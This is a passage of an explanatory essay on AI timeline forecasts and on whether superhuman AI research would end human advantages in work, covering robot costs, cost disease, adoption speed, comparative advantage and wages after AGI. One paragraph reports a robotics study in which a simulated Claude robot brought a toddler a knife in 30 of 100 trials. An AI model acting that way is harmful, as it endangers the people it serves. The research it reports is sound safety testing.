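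In August the group added a method based on uplift, which assumes that the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's central values were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a starting uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's repeated trial, the date would be about a year later. With the uplift of 4 in Anthropic's survey, it would be September 2027. So with this method, a large disagreement about today's uplift changes the date by less than two years.

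The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%.

After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

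They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the uplift reported by its staff gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure of 1.7. Those runs give a median of February 2027.

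The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from the same company. Their inputs also include METR's partly redacted estimate and the staff's opinions of their own speed. The February date also relies on keeping only the model runs that match the observed speed-up. If the model gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance, either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. Keeping only the matching runs makes sense if something unlikely happened, but if the model is wrong, it means relying on a model that failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues are looking for the fault but have not yet reached a firm conclusion.

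Kwa has built a much simpler version with eight parameters. It does not model research taste as a separate stage, and it assumes that AI takes over a growing share f of research tasks. A human workforce of L people then does the work of L / (1 − f) people, so when AI does 99% of the tasks, the same people do the work of a hundred times as many. In February 2026, Kwa's model predicted that AI would reach 99% around 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, but it also gives the model fewer ways to represent what makes research hard.

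Kwa's date and the newest AI Futures dates are about five years apart, but they aren't directly comparable, because Kwa made his forecast nine months before METR's assessment and was predicting a different event. A team of AI researchers could outperform an all-human team while people were still better at more than 1% of the tasks. AI could also do 99% of the tasks but be so bad at the rest that no company would give up its human staff.

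| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Most likely year 2027; medians 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
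| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Only the last row concerns work in general, and METR's assessment supports it least. Tadepalli objects that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings give no reason to expect an AI that is superhuman at that research to soon surpass the top experts in everything else.

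## Whether faster AI research would end human advantages in all work

Tadepalli's objection applies to premise 4 in general. An AI that is superhuman at AI research may still be a poor nurse, so anyone who expects humans to lose their advantage in all work has to explain how skill at improving AI leads to skill at nursing.

### How better AI research could spread to other work

The usual explanation for how faster AI research would end human advantages is that it would produce AI that learns faster. Today's models need far more examples than people do, and reducing that number is an AI research problem. A model that could learn a trade from a few weeks of recordings would not need a huge collection of data for each trade. Such AI could also design cheaper robots and the factories to build them. It might train its own judgement, for instance by predicting the results of thousands of old research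 projects and then checking its predictions.

Robotics offers some evidence that general ability carries over to new kinds of work. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not control a robot dog on its own because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same set of tasks without help, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. That team consisted of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, so the human baseline is weak, but the improvement between the two models is large.

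The transfer is far from automatic, though. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. But a model may recognize in text that toddlers should not have knives and still misjudge what is happening in the room.

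### Skills that depend on a place or on waiting

Some knowledge comes only from working in a particular place. A district nurse learns which patients play down their pain, and a maintenance engineer learns which valve sticks in cold weather. Nobody has written these things down, so an AI in a data centre cannot discover them, however fast it runs.

One reply is that AI can practise too, and that copies of a model can share what each has learned. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of such practice, in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot and tries each of ten household and industrial tasks five times. The model keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then scored in new rooms with different lighting and task details. If such notes work well, a million robots could gain more experience in a week than any person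 does in a career.

Sharing knowledge between places helps only with what those places have in common. An AI would learn a lot about hospitals from the notes of ten thousand of them, but not which patients on a particular ward play down their pain. To learn that, it would have to work on the ward for a while, as a new nurse does. The need for local knowledge therefore delays the end of a human lead, and the length of the delay depends on how soon people let AI work in these places.

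Other skills depend on results that take a fixed time to arrive. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with four years of design and analysis and six of waiting to see how patients do. An AI that did the design and analysis instantly would still need six years. It could also save time by choosing better candidates. If people need an average of three attempts, one after another, to find a drug that works, they take 30 years, while an AI that succeeded at the first attempt would need six. Simulations might shorten the wait, but somebody would first have to check them against real patients.

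Waiting for clinical trials limits how fast medicine can improve, but it doesn't make people better than AI at designing drugs, because human researchers have to wait for the same trials. People's advantage is the experience they already have, and much of that is in published papers and trial records that an AI can read.

### Physical work and the price of robots

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already do most physical tasks in some setting, but almost never as cheaply as people. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that the study covers about 900 US occupations and 19,000 tasks, and that physical tasks take up 46% of working time. Robots can do 74% of this physical work, or 34% of all work, though often only in places arranged for them, such as an assembly line. Even there, they can do little of a nurse's or general repairer's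 job. They compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of tasks.

Welding shows why the two figures are so far apart. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Anthropic projects that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, the 0.3% will take 40 years to reach 10%. The past rate is about 3% a year, which makes robots about 70% cheaper after 40 years. A faster fall would bring the date much closer:

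| Yearly fall in robot prices | Time until robots are 70% cheaper |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 years |
| 10% | 11 to 12 years |
| 20% | 5 to 6 years |

中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that the projection also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If AI made office work very cheap, physical work might become scarce by comparison and its wages might rise, so robots would compete sooner. Wages might instead fall as office workers looked for physical jobs. The cost estimates include the robot, installation, upkeep, electricity and human supervision. Better software could quickly reduce the supervision, but someone still has to build, install and repair each machine. The study relied on Claude to estimate many of the figures. It also includes a separate scenario with faster progress.

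The 40-year figure assumes that robotics continues at its old pace, so it doesn't refute premise 4, which is about what happens if that pace changes. It does show how large a change the premise requires. A 20% price cut would raise the share only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Of the physical tasks still beyond them, about 2% have come within their reach annually, and at that rate half of the remaining tasks would still be beyond them after 34 years. Forecasters also have a poor record in robotics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

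Cost is also separate from quality. A robot might weld better than a person but cost five times as much, or cost less and weld worse. The 0.3% figure is an estimate of where robots could replace people at a profit, and the 74% figure includes tasks that robots can perform even if a skilled person does them better.

### The tasks that are left

If AI reduces 80% of the time a job takes to zero, the other 20% remains, and the job goes only five times faster. In general, if a share f of the time disappears, the job goes

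1 / (1 − f)

times faster, the same multiplier as in Kwa's model of AI research. Making AI faster at tasks it already does adds little. An AI that does the 80% ten times as fast as a person makes the whole job 3.6 times faster, and an infinitely fast one only raises that to 5. Taking over more tasks matters much more. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed of the job, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

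The same leftover tasks can preserve a human lead in quality. As long as a job includes one essential task that people do better, a person using AI will do the whole job better than AI alone. The experts who expected machines to do every task decades before they could do every occupation may have had such tasks in mind.

The formula also applies to a simple economy. Suppose people need all kinds of work in fixed proportions, machines do the automated tasks at no cost, and workers move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by 11% a year. After 44 years AI does 99% of the tasks, but growth is still 11% because the last 1% limits total output. Growth explodes only if AI takes over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate or finishes them all.

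Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study more realistic economies and stress the same limit. They build on economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories make far more goods per worker, so concerts become expensive relative to goods. As the products of fast-improving industries get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to industries that improve slowly. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

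The limit's strength depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, as it does in AI research. If AI made half of all work 100 times as productive and left the other half unchanged, total output would rise tenfold if σ were 1 but would not quite double if σ were 0.5.

Computers show how much the other inputs matter. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. He still thinks AI may well raise US growth above the 2% a year it has averaged for 150 years. In the fastest scenario in another of his papers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30%, which would double it in under three, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows for.

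But slow growth in the whole economy would not show that people had kept their lead. Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that AI could completely transform large sectors while total growth stagnated. In the example with σ at 0.5, the economy only doubles even though half of all work becomes 100 times as productive. People in that half might no longer be better than AI at anything.

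### How fast AI would spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a long delay between AI becoming able to do a job and people using it for that job. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they predict that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow", on a timescale of decades. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built with them, and people's adoption of those products, each of which advances at its own pace. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, they also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

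Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view even for AI that can improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI system. Law, liability and trust are such limits. Before an AI can prescribe drugs in a hospital, a regulator has to permit it, an insurer has to cover its mistakes and patients have to accept it.

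People use AI for far fewer job tasks than it could do. Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could do in theory with the tasks people were using Claude for at work. In computing and mathematics, models could do 94% of the tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%. The gap would be smaller if the comparison included other companies' models, and models may be able to do some of the 94% only badly.

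People who expect a faster spread reply that AI itself could do much of the work of adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI that can do any remote job could join a company as a new employee does, with an email account and access to the files. It could also gather the safety evidence that regulators want. Competition would put pressure on companies and governments that waited. This argument is fairly convincing for office work, but much less so for work that needs a robot, a licence or a patient's consent.

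Legal and social limits on AI affect employment more directly than they affect the quality of AI's work. If an AI diagnosed illness better than every doctor but the law prevented hospitals from using it, doctors would keep their jobs. The limits affect quality only where AI needs real use to improve. For example, a ban on AI nurses would stop AI from learning what nurses learn on the ward.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagrees with premise 4's order of events. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gives only about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He argues that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that progress needs experiments and real-world data as well as thinking. He expects AI to cause very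 fast economic growth eventually, but only after it has automated much of the economy and the extra output has paid for more chips and data. If he is right, an explosion would come too late to be the cause of humans losing their lead in most work.

His median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He expected AI's speed advantage to shrink as it took on tasks that evolution has prepared people to do well. This applies Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easy for machines but perception and movement are hard. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He thinks automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains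 of the people who do it now.

Later evidence counts against parts of Erdil's argument. GPT-5, released four months after he wrote, was 90 times faster than professionals on GDPval's office tasks, not counting the time to check its work. Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in AI progress before broad automation, but METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That is still far below the tenfold acceleration to which he gave a 10% chance, and it happened while Anthropic's computing power was growing fast.

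### Being better and being employed

People can keep working even when AI is better at everything. If an AI system and a person can each make designs or write letters, the relevant comparison is how many designs each gives up to write a letter.

| | Designs in a day | Letters in a day | Designs given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as the person at designs and 20 times as productive at letters. But the person gives up fewer designs for each letter, and so has a comparative advantage in letters. Suppose they trade at 0.3 designs per letter. The person writes ten letters in a day and trades them for three designs, instead of making one design. The AI's owner gives up three designs for the ten letters, whereas having the AI write them would have meant making five fewer designs. Both gain, and the person writes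 letters for a living despite being far worse at it than the AI.

The gain is limited because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have the AI do the same work. The AI could write the ten letters in a twentieth of a day. If a day of its time costs $1,000, the letters are worth at most $50. If the price of a day falls to $10, they are worth at most 50 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage, but can buy a day's food with 50 cents only if food has also become much cheaper.

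Trade also has to save the AI more time than it takes to arrange. If explaining what it needs and checking the result takes more than a twentieth of a day, the AI would finish sooner by writing the letters itself. Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison of people after AGI to ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* In principle we could gain by trading with ants, since our time has better uses than carrying crumbs, but we have no way to tell them what to carry.

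### Wages after AGI

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, including physical work through machines. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary.

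In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to humans because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere, even if humans are no better at it.

Wages then depend on how much computing power it would take to replace a worker. They stay above zero but stop rising as the economy grows. If the economy had 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replicate all human work, workers would receive at most 1% of total income. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working after AGI, whereas the economy would collapse if that happened today.

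Total wages would still be no lower than before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce everything as they did before. They could earn their old wages there, so in an efficient economy workers as a group must earn at least as much outside it. In the letters example, 50 cents would have to buy what a day's work used to buy. But Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centre owners might outbid the workers for both.

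Individual workers could do much worse than the total suggests. If computing power is the limiting factor, automation is gradual and people have time to move to other tasks. If new algorithms are the limiting factor and computing power is plentiful, a worker's wage can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that depended on their skill. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* finds something similar for 2030. Wages hold steady or rise if AI at most doubles normal growth, but knowledge workers lose out if growth is faster than any in history.

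Other economists reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what AI can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages may rise forever if people can always move to more complex tasks in sufficient numbers, but collapse if the complexity of human work has a limit and AI reaches it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that people would stay employed even with unlimited computing power if there were one essential physical task that AI could never do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed to decide what AI should do, verify the results and accept liability for them. This argument depends on AI remaining a poor judge of its own work, or on people insisting on a human judge.

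Restrepo also finds that AI scientists would raise the growth rate without causing a singularity. But he takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy built chips faster, as Erdil expects, growth could keep accelerating.

### What would happen to each human advantage

A software explosion would probably end people's lead in intellectual work that AI can learn from written records, simulations and quick feedback. That includes programming, analysis and most office tasks, although AI may overtake people at many of these without an explosion. People would keep their lead longer in work that depends on physical skill, local knowledge or results that take a long time to appear, because AI systems would need experience in hospitals and on building sites, and manufacturers would have to produce the robots. AI might eventually overtake people in this work too, but the timing would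 depend on factories, trials and permits as well as on algorithms.

People would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, because their work would still save some computing power. But that work would be worth less and less compared with the rest of the economy, and possibly too little to live on if land and energy became expensive.

A singularity would not stop people from valuing some work because a human made it. It also would not by itself give a machine the legal authority to sign a contract or make it responsible for its mistakes. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch. He may be right about treatment, since patients mainly want to get better, but more computing power would not help with a condolence letter, which people value because a person wrote it.
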